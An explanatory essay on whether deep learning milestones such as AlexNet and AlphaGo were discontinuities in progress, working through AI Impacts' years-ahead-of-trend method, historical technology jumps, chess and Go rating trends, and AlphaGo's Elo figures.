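# Were AlphaGo, ImageNet and Other Deep Learning Milestones Discontinuities?

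## How the size of a jump in progress is measured

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs that learn a task from examples. The programs are neural networks, which consist of many simple units stacked in layers. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the result to the next layer. In a network that classifies images, the first layer receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values, and the last layer outputs a label such as "cat". The computer sets the weights during training by comparing the network's outputs with the correct answers for a great many examples, each time shifting every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller.

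Several results made deep learning famous. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that labels photographs, won the yearly ImageNet competition by a wide margin. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. People remember both as sudden leaps. To judge whether a result was a leap, one has to know how much progress came before it and how fast that progress was going, because a program can be far better than its predecessors and still arrive roughly when one would expect from the earlier trend.

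One way to measure a jump in progress comes from the *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, began in 2015 and last updated substantially in 2020. The group defines a *discontinuity* as progress that arrives well before the date expected from extrapolating the past trend, and it measures the size of a discontinuity in years. It is interested in discontinuities because of what they could mean for future AI. AI Impacts argues that if AI reaches human level through a large discontinuity, its arrival is more likely to be early, surprise people, shift power abruptly and be dangerous.

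Past results are some of the little evidence on whether progress will jump around the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts found none of the usual arguments for such a jump convincing. The group would think further discontinuities around AGI more likely, though, if recent AI progress turned out to contain at least one substantial discontinuity on a metric that people had already been working to improve. A jump on a task that nobody had tried hard at is much weaker evidence.

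### From a metric to a number of years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as it stood in December 2019. A researcher first picks a metric. For a new cotton gin, this might be the weight of cotton that one worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning it, the number of injuries or the price of cotton itself. The same invention can jump on one metric and not on another. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost of a given amount of explosive power. The group tried to keep to metrics that somebody cares about and left out those that could be made up to contain a jump, such as the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street. It also excluded the step from zero to one, because by that measure the first scooter would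 represent infinitely many years of progress in the number of scooters.

The next step is to choose a baseline, which is the earlier data and the line or curve that represents them. AI Impacts assumes that a trend is either linear (the same amount added each year) or exponential (the same percentage added each year) unless it is very clearly something else. It calculates the past rate as the average progress between the first and last points of the stretch that the researcher has chosen. This is cruder than a line of best fit because only two points determine the slope, so the result depends heavily on where the researcher starts the stretch. The starting point can change as new data come in. AI Impacts keeps the old rate after one surprising result, but after two in a row it accepts that progress has entered a faster phase and begins a new trend.

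The rest is arithmetic:

years ahead of trend = (new value − last record) ÷ past rate − years since the last record

In an example from AI Impacts, a record stood at 600 units five years ago, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and a new development takes the record to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the development is 95 years ahead of trend. For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values. If the record of 600 had been growing by a third of one per cent a year (also 2 units at that level), the step to 800 would equal about 86 years of growth, and the discontinuity would be about 81 years.

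*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest span grew from 176 metres to 564, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres. At the old rate, that increase would have taken about 130 years, but it took two.

The formula ends by subtracting the time that has passed, so it measures how early progress arrives. If a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress in one afternoon, the formula gives zero, because the burst only makes up for the pause.

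### Ten years, a hundred years, and "robust"

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity *substantial* if it is at least 10 years ahead of trend and *large* if it is at least 100. These round numbers mean different things in different fields. Where progress has been very slow, a modest improvement can be centuries ahead of trend. By Wikipedia's data, the record height for a structure took about seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13, so the first big pyramid, at 62.5 metres, was bound to be more than a thousand years ahead. In a fast-moving field, even 10 years is hard to reach. If four years normally transform the state of the art, a program that arrives four years early could upset a whole industry and still not count as substantial. Much of the argument about deep learning milestones concerns results of that size, which can be unusual without being substantial discontinuities.

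Poor data can also make a jump measure as large. If earlier records are few or scattered, many different lines fit them about equally well, and a new point that is a century ahead of the chosen line may not be surprising. AI Impacts therefore had a researcher judge, for each discontinuity, whether the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell outside any plausible continuation of it. If so, the discontinuity is *robust*. The flashes of light that argon produces when an explosion shocks it were about a thousand years ahead of the trend in the brightness of artificial light, but they were not judged robust because the earlier data points were few and far apart. The test is subjective, and it is the most important part of the method when the record is short, as it was for AlexNet, which entered the ImageNet competition after it had run for two years.

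### What the investigation found

The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from ship sizes to syphilis deaths. Twenty of the trends contained at least one substantial discontinuity, and 15 contained at least one large one. The 88 substantial discontinuities came from 63 events, since one event can show up in several trends. Only ten of the events were both robust and large. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) lists them: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun (a German gun of the First World War that threw shells about 25 miles up), the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and YBa2Cu3O7, a superconductor that works at a temperature above 90 kelvin. Grace expected further checking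 to change the list by an entry or two and would have been surprised by more than three changes.

The transatlantic flight shows how smooth progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster year by year since 1903, and by 1919 they were much faster than ships, but until then none could fly far enough to cross the ocean. When their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed, the crossing averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Range and speed may both have improved gradually, but the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped because an aeroplane's speed didn't count until it could fly the whole distance.

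Jumps were also much more common on some kinds of metric than on others. AI Impacts distinguishes *features*, which are good to have but not the main goal (the size of a ship), from *performance proxies*, which are close to the main goal (cotton cleaned per worker per day). The sixteen trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the six trends in product performance had two in total, neither of them large. A Go program's playing strength and an image classifier's error rate look much more like performance proxies, because they are close to what the engineers were trying to improve. Six trends are little evidence for a general rule, but they give some reason to expect fairly steady progress on AI benchmarks that many teams care about.

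AI Impacts found a substantial discontinuity in 53% of the trends it investigated, and one that was both robust and large in 32%. Neither figure is a base rate for technology in general, because the group went looking for jumps. It asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for abrupt graphs, and offered rewards of between $50 and $500 for a strong historical example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. From some ninety suggestions, it kept mainly those that looked promising and had usable data. AI Impacts describes the result as a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump, with the small qualification that it may have missed some discontinuities because it covered only part of the history of some trends.

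Nuño Sempere, who had earlier researched ship sizes for the same project, tried to get around the problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He read up on 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of the history of technology, whose editors had no reason to favour sudden ones. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big. Assuming that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, he estimated that 4 in 50 technologies, or roughly 10%, have a large and robust discontinuity at some point. He made these judgements without calculating anything, and warned that a person interested in discontinuities may see too many. In the comments, a member of the AI Impacts team suggested that even this estimate might be too high, because some entries, such as robotics, are so broad that one would expect a jump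 somewhere in them. Sempere checked his data and found the same share of big discontinuities, 24%, among broad and narrow entries.

Both figures describe whole trends, but AlphaGo and AlexNet are single results. For a single result, the more useful figure in Grace's summary is that 1.4% of new data points in a trend were robust and large discontinuities, although those points accounted for 14% of all the progress. This figure, too, comes from trends that people suspected of jumping, but AlphaGo and AlexNet are not a random sample of the thousands of results that AI researchers publish either. They are famous because they looked like leaps, so they must be more likely to be discontinuities than ordinary results are. How much more likely is unclear, so the base rate can only be a starting point, and each milestone needs its own calculation.

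### The two AI trends and their scales

Only two of the 38 trends, the ratings of chess programs and the error rates in the ImageNet competition, concerned AI, and neither contained a substantial discontinuity. Grace remarked that two is not very many, and the trends did not include Go, the case people most wanted to settle. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere quotes a list of promising research projects in which AI Impacts called it particularly important to check the recent Go programs, taking into account the hardware they ran on.

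Chess and Go programs both have Elo ratings. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses the scale to follow the best chess programs since 1985. A player's rating rises and falls with the results of games, and the difference between two ratings predicts how a match between the players will go. The standard formula is

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

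where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss nothing. Two players with equal ratings should each score 50%. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger player an expected 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, a lead of 400 gives 91% and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The absolute numbers drop out, and a step from 1,000 to 1,200 points means the same as a step from 3,000 to 3,200.

Each 400-point difference in Elo rating multiplies the ratio between two players' expected scores by ten, so Elo is already a logarithmic scale. If the best program gains the same number of points every year, it should beat the previous year's best by the same margin each time, so a straight line on an Elo chart naturally represents steady progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* therefore assumed a linear trend for the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. It found only one notable departure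 between 1984 and 2018, a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the trend rate.

Error rates, the share of cases that a program gets wrong, have no such built-in scale, so someone has to choose one. A plain chart of the percentages shows a fall from 50% to 49% as the same size as a fall from 2% to 1%, though the second halves the number of mistakes and is presumably far harder to achieve. For this reason, AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* considered two other scales more plausible. On a logarithmic scale, every halving of the error rate counts as the same amount of progress. The other scale uses the reciprocal, 1 divided by the error rate, which is the average number of cases per mistake, and on it each halving counts for twice as much as the one before.

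The size of a jump can depend heavily on the choice of measure. Suppose a program has an error rate of 40%, the best program two years later has 32%, and a new program reaches 16% a year after that.

| Scale | Start | After 2 years | After 3 years | Past rate per year | Years ahead of trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 40% | 32% | 16% | 4 points | 3 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | −1.32 | −1.64 | −2.64 | −0.16 | 5.2 |
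| Reciprocal (cases per mistake) | 2.5 | 3.125 | 6.25 | 0.3125 | 9 |

On the same data, the new program is 3 years ahead of trend on the raw error rate and 9 years ahead on the reciprocal, just short of a substantial discontinuity. The results differ because the past rate of progress comes from high error rates, where a given drop in errors changes the reciprocal little, while the new result is at a lower error rate, where the same drop changes it much more. Any program that cuts errors sharply will therefore look more sudden on the reciprocal scale than on the raw one. With the real ImageNet figures, AI Impacts found AlexNet 3 years ahead of trend on the raw error rate, 4 on the logarithm and 6 on the reciprocal.

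## Chess and Go programs before AlphaGo

The baseline for AlphaGo is the progress of earlier Go programs, but the record of that progress is patchy. Chess has a much better record, which shows what steady progress in a board game looks like. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) ranks chess programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware, at the time limits of human tournaments. Its ratings go back to 1984. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) covers 162,991 games played by 435 combinations of program and computer.

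### Chess from 1984 to 2018

A chess program chooses its move by looking ahead through its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. The resulting positions form a branching tree that soon grows too big to follow to the end of the game. The program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is winning from features such as the pieces each side has left.

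Faster computers let programs search deeper, which makes them play better. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson measured the gain from deeper search by playing versions of his chess program Belle against each other. Each extra level of search added about 200 Elo points to a program rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes the experiment and cites an estimate that searching one level deeper requires a computer six times as fast.

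Between 1985 and 2007, the top rating on the SSDF list rose fairly smoothly, by about 50 points a year. Grace's data on the causes are very noisy, but they are consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress in computer chess. The list had no jump in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though Deep Blue ran on special hardware and was never on the list. AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to that match, which was heavily covered in the press. But programs that gain 50 points a year will eventually pass the best human, and that event will be famous even if progress is smooth.

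The one visible jump came when a program called Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists* gives its rating on 26 September 2008 as 3238. AI Impacts dates the jump to 2008 and puts its size at four years of progress in its chess study, but dates it to 2007 and puts its size at "a bit over five years of progress at previous rates" in its article on AGI. Both figures probably come from the same data. The AGI article leaves out the last step of the formula, which subtracts the time since the last record. The data are year-end ratings, so one year had passed, and subtracting it from a bit over five years leaves a bit over four years ahead of trend. The dates probably differ because the jump falls between the year-end ratings for 2007 and 2008, so it can be dated to either year.

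Part of the jump came from faster hardware rather than better chess programming. In 2008 the SSDF replaced its test computers, which doubled the processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores and moved the programs to a 64-bit operating system. The average program on the list gained 120 points, or 2.4 years of ordinary progress. Computers had been getting faster all along, but the SSDF recorded several years of that improvement when it changed machines. The top ratings also jumped on two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, which had kept their hardware the same, so Rybka 3 was a real advance as well. Without the 120 points, the jump was worth about three years of progress, which makes Rybka 3 about two years ahead of trend.

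The SSDF has also shifted its rating scale down, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, by about 70 points in 1989 and another 100 in 2000, when the top programs' ratings had become too high compared with human ones. AI Impacts took its data from Wikipedia's list of year-end leaders and did not verify them. If that list uses the ratings as the SSDF published them, without correcting for these shifts, it understates the progress made across those years, and the 2008 jump was worth somewhat less than four years of progress at the earlier rate.

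### Neural networks in chess

The programs behind this trend used hand-written evaluation functions. Chess programs that used neural networks came later and were at first much weaker than the best programs of their time. The blogger srconstantin notes that Giraffe, a 2015 program that learned to evaluate positions with a deep network, had an Elo rating of only 2412, about the level of the best programs of the late 1990s.

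Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with a neural network in place of the handwritten formula. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* puts AlphaZero's rating just below 3500 in 2017, based on a small and unclearly labelled chart that DeepMind published. The top rating on the SSDF list was 3529 in 2019 and 3558 in July 2020. AlphaZero was therefore about as strong as the best conventional programs, as far as one can compare ratings from different sources.

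Stockfish, a leading free program, added a small neural network to its evaluation with version 12, later in 2020. In the SSDF's list of May 2023, Stockfish 12 has 3549 points, slightly fewer than the leader had before Stockfish 12 was released. The leader in 2023 was Lc0, a neural program in the style of AlphaZero, with 3610 points, the first rating above 3600. That was 39 points more than the Lc0 version the SSDF had tested before, a gain of less than a year's progress at the pre-2008 rate. From Deep Rybka 3 to Lc0, the top rating rose by 372 points in under fifteen years, or about 25 points a year, half the pre-2008 rate. Neural evaluation didn't produce a jump on this list or restore the old pace.

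Other lists suggest faster progress. In *Progress over the last 18 years*, a chess programming forum post, Banks observed that the latest one-processor version of Stockfish was 950 points stronger than Spike 1.1, which won the 2006 CCRL Amateur Championship. That comes to 53 points a year, but this overstates the trend because the best program of 2006 was Rybka, not Spike.

Chess ratings may have a ceiling, which would hide a jump. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) predicted that ratings would soon level off because the best programs seemed to be approaching perfect play. Near such a limit, even a much better method of evaluating positions would gain few points, since its opponents already make hardly any mistakes. However, AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound to chess performance, and the top rating was still rising in 2023. The slower rise since 2008 fits an approaching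 ceiling but doesn't prove that there is one. Either way, chess is weaker evidence about neural networks than its smooth curve suggests, because they reached the top of the rating list when programs were already far beyond any human player.

### Why Go was harder, and what changed in 2006

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Players have many more legal moves to choose from than in chess, so the tree of possible continuations grows much faster. It is also hard to write a formula for who is ahead, because all stones are alike and whether a group of them will survive can depend on a fight that has hardly begun. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, Nick Wedd's analysis of public games between people and programs, notes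 that from about 2000 to 2006 faster processors did little to strengthen Go programs. Go programs had no good way to use the extra speed, which chess programs could use to search deeper.

Monte Carlo tree search solved this problem by replacing the formula with random games. The program starts from the current position and follows the tree of moves it has already explored until it reaches a new position, which it adds to the tree. From there it plays the game out to the end with more or less random moves, and it records the winner at every position along the path. After thousands of these playouts, it makes the move it has tried most often. The average result of thousands of random games gives a good deal of information about who is ahead, although a single game gives almost none, and the program gradually concentrates its playouts on the sensible lines of play.

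The program has to divide its playouts between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. A rule from 2006 called UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees") does this by always following the move with the highest value of

wins ÷ visits + c × √(ln N ÷ visits)

where "visits" is the number of playouts that have gone through the move, N is the number that have gone through the position before it, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose that c is 1 and a position has had 100 playouts. Move A has won 48 out of 80, and move B has won 10 out of 20. Move A has the better record, 60% against 50%, but it scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84, while B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98. The next playout therefore goes to B. If B keeps losing, its first term shrinks and the program goes back to A.

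More computing power now meant more playouts, and many processors could share the work. In a 2008 test that Grace reports, each doubling of computation added roughly 100 Elo points, though the gain shrank as the programs got stronger. In the middle of the range, a program won about 65% of its games against a copy of itself with half the computing power.

### One stone a year

Go players measure strength in ranks. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu. The next rank is 1 dan, and amateur ranks then rise to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. One amateur rank corresponds to one handicap stone, so a 3 dan should have even chances against a 1 dan who gets about two extra stones at the start.

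Grace concluded in 2013 that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Her early evidence comes from the Ing Cup, a competition for Go programs that ran until 2000. The winner played strong teenage trainees, who were about 6 dan, and the prize grew as the handicap got smaller. Progress there was a little under a stone a year but uneven. The winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and at another point it didn't change for three years. For later years she used KGS, a server where people and programs play each other and receive ranks. Zen, the strongest program there, was gaining close to one rank a year.

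One of Wedd's examples allows a rough check. At the end of 1997, three trainees each gave 11 stones to Handtalk, then the world's leading program, and one of them won. Wedd counts that result as about 6 kyu. In January 2012, Zen reached 5 dan on KGS in games at moderate speed. That is a gain of ten ranks in fourteen years, or about 0.7 a year.

Progress was faster than the average rate at first, then slowed. Zen was 3 dan by August 2010, according to the forum thread *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* (2010). Its fastest-playing account reached 5 dan in June 2011 and 6 dan in March 2012, a gain of three ranks in 19 months. When the forum user yoyoma (2012), in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, asked how long 7 dan would take, 22 of 27 voters chose two years or less. One member said that even two years would be a major slowdown, but reaching 7 dan took almost four years.

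These ranks somewhat overstate how strong the programs were. Zen reached 6 dan playing at about 15 seconds a move, which suits computers, and forum members thought fast-playing programs ranked about a stone higher than slower ones. Zen also ran on much better hardware than people had at home, and one member guessed that it would play a few stones weaker on a home computer. Under more ordinary conditions, the best programs of 2012 were therefore about 4 to 5 dan, which is very strong for an amateur but several stones weaker than the top professionals.

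The slowdown may partly reflect who was working on Go. According to *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS*, Zen won the yearly championship for programs on KGS every year from 2011 to 2017. The public record for those years is therefore largely a record of Zen, which Grace lists among the programs that one or two people developed.

### Weaknesses in the data

Wedd lists several problems with his own data. The programs ran on whatever hardware their owners brought. At one event in November 2014 they ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics cards in October 2015. The human players' ranks come from national associations and Go servers that disagree considerably, and Wedd treats nearly all of them alike. He also assumes that one stone is the same difference in skill at every level, that three professional ranks make one stone, and that a professional 9 dan equals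 an amateur 9 dan. The trend in stones per year depends on all these conversions.

Each game also gives only a loose limit on the program's strength. In February 2016, Zen received a four-stone handicap against Atsushi Ida, an 8 dan professional, and won. By Wedd's conversion, Ida is worth about 8⅔ amateur dan and the handicap about 3½ stones, so the win suggests Zen was probably not much weaker than amateur 5 dan. It gives no upper limit. One forum member who looked through the game thought four stones had been too many and Zen had played just well enough to keep its lead.

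KGS ranks are based on many more games, but they have a similar weakness at the top, where there are few opponents. When Zen first reached 7 dan in January 2016, most of its games had been against weaker players who received a moderate handicap, and it had played only one even game against a 7 dan. Over the next few days it beat two 6 dan players, two 7 dan players and two 8 dan players, which made the rank more believable.

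For the years before programs played on servers, the best available evidence is often the recollection of people in the field. David Fotland, who wrote the Go program The Many Faces of Go, warned that the early figures are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. A point on the early trend could be off by several stones, so a jump of one or two stones would be undetectable there, and only a much larger one could count as robust.

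### Neural networks before AlphaGo's announcement

DeepMind announced AlphaGo on 27 January 2016, three months after the program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in private. Other Go programmers had begun using deep networks in late 2014. A network trained on records of strong players' games can predict a strong player's next move, and a program can use these predictions to focus its playouts on the most promising moves.

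One or two researchers built Facebook's Go program, darkforest. Miles Brundage's early 2016 commentary, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, reports that the best version, darkfmcts3, combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search and held a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier. Its largest configuration used 64 graphics cards. The developers believed it would have beaten a version of Zen in a tournament around that time if not for a glitch.

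A new experimental version of Zen, Zen19X, reportedly also used neural networks. It reached 7 dan on 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind's announcement, which was too soon to have borrowed anything from it. Yoyoma remarked that two days earlier this would have been the biggest news in computer Go in four years. Zen19X ran on a single server with 24 processor cores.

These results raise the baseline for AlphaGo by an amount that depends on the date used. The best public rank was still 6 dan when AlphaGo played Fan Hui in October 2015, and was about to become 7 dan when the match became public. One rank is a year of progress at Grace's rate, but four years at the pace of 2012 to 2016. Zen's gain in January 2016 shows that neural networks could improve a Go program by about a stone without a large company's computers. By August 2016, when AlphaGo's design was public, Zen had reached 8 dan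 with four graphics cards and a second network that estimates who is winning, according to the thread *Zen19K 8d* (2016).

### Forecasts of superhuman Go

Before AlphaGo, AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* described Go programs as "not yet superhuman, but getting close". Others had put numbers on it. Brundage collected three of them:

| Forecaster | Year | Basis | Forecast | Implied date |
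| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Extrapolation of the trend | 4 years | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone | 2014 | Own judgement | About 10 years | About 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a form of poker | 2015 | Own judgement | 5 years at most | By 2020 |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Brundage, writing before that match, chose 2016. Yamashita's prediction was therefore one or two years too early and Coulom's about seven years too late, while Bowling's was right. After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, people at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had expected such a result to take another decade. Coulom had expected this, but Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts,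 and he and others had called Coulom too pessimistic before the win was announced. About a year earlier, game AI specialists at a meeting had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go.

Yamashita's and Coulom's dates are each close to the result of extending a different part of the trend. On Wedd's scale, the top professionals were three stones above Zen in March 2012. At one stone a year, programs would have caught up in early 2015. If each stone after Zen's 7 dan in January 2016 took as long as the last one did, programs would gain the remaining two stones by late 2023. Coulom gave his estimate in the middle of the stall, when Zen had gone two years without a new rank. Both calculations assume that the same individuals and small university teams would keep working on Go much as before.

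## How far ahead of trend AlphaGo was

DeepMind's two *Nature* papers on AlphaGo, published in January 2016 and October 2017, together give Elo ratings for four successive versions of the program and for the strongest programs before it, so one can calculate how many years ahead of trend each version was. The result depends on how fast Go programs had been improving, when the last record before AlphaGo was set, and how meaningful an Elo rating is for a program that no human can beat.

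### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Like earlier programs, AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, but it guided the search with two deep neural networks. One of them, the *policy network*, assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe first training it to predict strong amateurs' moves, using nearly 30 million positions from KGS games. On positions it had not trained on, it picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group. The researchers then had it play earlier copies of itself and adjusted its weights to make the moves from won games more likely. The resulting network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program,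 which ran 100,000 playouts per move.

The *value network* predicts who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results, because consecutive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same winner. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the policy network play more than 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on a single position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as on the training positions. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing many games to the end with the policy network and averaging the results, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

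The search puts the two networks together. At every position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(all visits) ÷ (1 + visits)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the policy network's probability for the move, "visits" is the number of simulations that have tried the move, "all visits" is the number that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and a position has had 100 simulations. An untried move to which the policy network gives a probability of 30% gets a bonus of 0.30 × 10 ÷ 1 = 3, so the program tries it almost at once. An untried move with a probability of 0.1% gets 0.01, and the program can ignore it. The older UCT rule divides by the number of visits, so an untried move has an infinite bonus and the program has to try every move at least once. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, so the policy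 network saves a great deal of work.

When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network predicts the winner, and a much cruder move-picker quickly plays the game out to the end. The program averages the two results and uses the average to update its estimate of every move that led to the position. When time runs out, it plays the move it has visited most.

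The 2017 program, AlphaGo Zero, was simpler. It used one network for both jobs and dropped the human games and the playouts (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). The network started with random weights and played against itself with the help of tree search. The search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so training shifted the network towards choosing the search's moves and predicting the actual winners. Each improvement to the network made the next round of searches stronger.

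### The ratings

| Program | Date | Hardware | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zen | 2015 | 8 processors | 1888 |
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 32 processors | 1929 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | October 2015 | 48 processors, 8 graphics cards | 2890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed (beat Fan Hui) | October 2015 | 1,202 processors, 176 graphics cards | 3140 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
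| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

In DeepMind's tournaments, AlphaGo running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. Every program had about five seconds a move, and the rival programs ran on the best hardware they supported.

To tie the scale to human players, the team fixed Fan Hui's rating at 2908, his rating on a public ranking site. He played ten games against the distributed version of AlphaGo in October 2015, five formal and five faster and informal. AlphaGo won all the formal games and three of the informal ones. Eight wins in ten correspond to a lead of about 240 points, which puts AlphaGo at about 3150, close to the published 3140. The calculations below use 3144, the rating given for the same version in the 2017 paper.

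### Converting points to years

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used these ratings in a 2021 debate about AlphaGo, assumed that Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year. That is a reasonable round figure, because DeepMind equated one amateur rank with about 230 points and Grace had found that Go programs gained about one rank a year.

Estimating how far ahead of trend AlphaGo was also requires the date of the previous record, which is ambiguous. The top KGS rank for a program had stood at 6 dan since March 2012. If the record dates from then, three and a half years of expected progress should be subtracted from AlphaGo's lead. But DeepMind tested the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, which may well have been stronger than the best program of 2012. If that version set the record in October 2015, there is nothing to subtract.

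| Step | Gain in points | Years of progress at 200 a year | Years ahead, rivals dated March 2012 | Years ahead, rivals dated October 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crazy Stone to the Fan Hui version | 1,215 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Fan Hui version to AlphaGo Lee | 595 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master | 1,119 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero | 327 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
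| All four steps | 3,256 | 16.3 | 10.7 | 14.3 |

No single step was at least ten years ahead of trend with either date. The whole run from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Zero was, with both dates, but it took two years and four versions of the program. AI Impacts measures each new record against the previous one, so at this rate AlphaGo was a series of moderate jumps rather than a substantial discontinuity.

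The group's rule of starting a new trend after two surprising results in a row makes the later steps look even smaller. The Fan Hui version and AlphaGo Lee were both ahead of trend, so the new trend would begin with them. AlphaGo gained 595 points in the five months between those versions, or about 1,430 a year. It gained another 1,119 points in the ten months to AlphaGo Master, or about 1,340 a year, which is close to the new trend. AlphaGo Zero added 327 points in the next nine months, or about 440 a year, which is far below the new trend but still more than twice the old rate. Two points five months apart are a weak basis for a trend, but this method gives two jumps of a few years' progress each, followed by a period of much faster progress.

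None of the steps is a substantial discontinuity unless the past rate was lower. DeepMind's table suggests that 200 points a year may be too high for the earlier programs. GnuGo, an old program ranked 5 kyu on KGS, has 431 points, and Crazy Stone, ranked 6 dan, has 1929. They are ten ranks apart, so each rank is worth about 150 points. The best programs gained about 0.7 ranks a year between the end of 1997 and January 2012, which makes 107 points a year. At that rate, the Fan Hui version would be 11.4 years ahead of trend if its rivals date from 2015, and 7.8 years ahead if they date from 2012. AlphaGo Master, measured against the old trend, would be 9.6 years ahead. AlphaGo therefore comes close to ten years ahead on several reasonable readings of the data, but it passes ten years in a single step only with both a slow past rate and the later date.

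Whether the first jump was robust also depends on the date assigned to the rival programs' ratings. Starting from Crazy Stone's rating in March 2012 and adding 200 points a year gives about 2,650 by October 2015. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui was roughly 500 points above that, or about two stones, and AlphaGo on one machine was only about 240 points above it. The older Go data could easily be wrong by that much. If the rivals' ratings are dated to 2015, the gap is over 1,200 points, which is more than any plausible error in the baseline.

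### Hardware and the two networks

AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than any earlier Go program, and its developers measured how much that helped. Silver and colleagues gave versions of different sizes two seconds a move:

| Processors | Graphics cards | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3079 |
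| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

Hardware alone made the largest version 987 points stronger than the smallest, which is nearly five years of progress at 200 points a year. This made Brundage less impressed. He wrote that the smallest version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest experimental version of Zen. "Slightly" understates its lead over Crazy Stone, which was 252 points, or an expected score of 81%. It also had only two seconds a move, while Crazy Stone had five. Still, 252 points is little more than a year of progress, so AlphaGo on one graphics card would have been an ordinary improvement.

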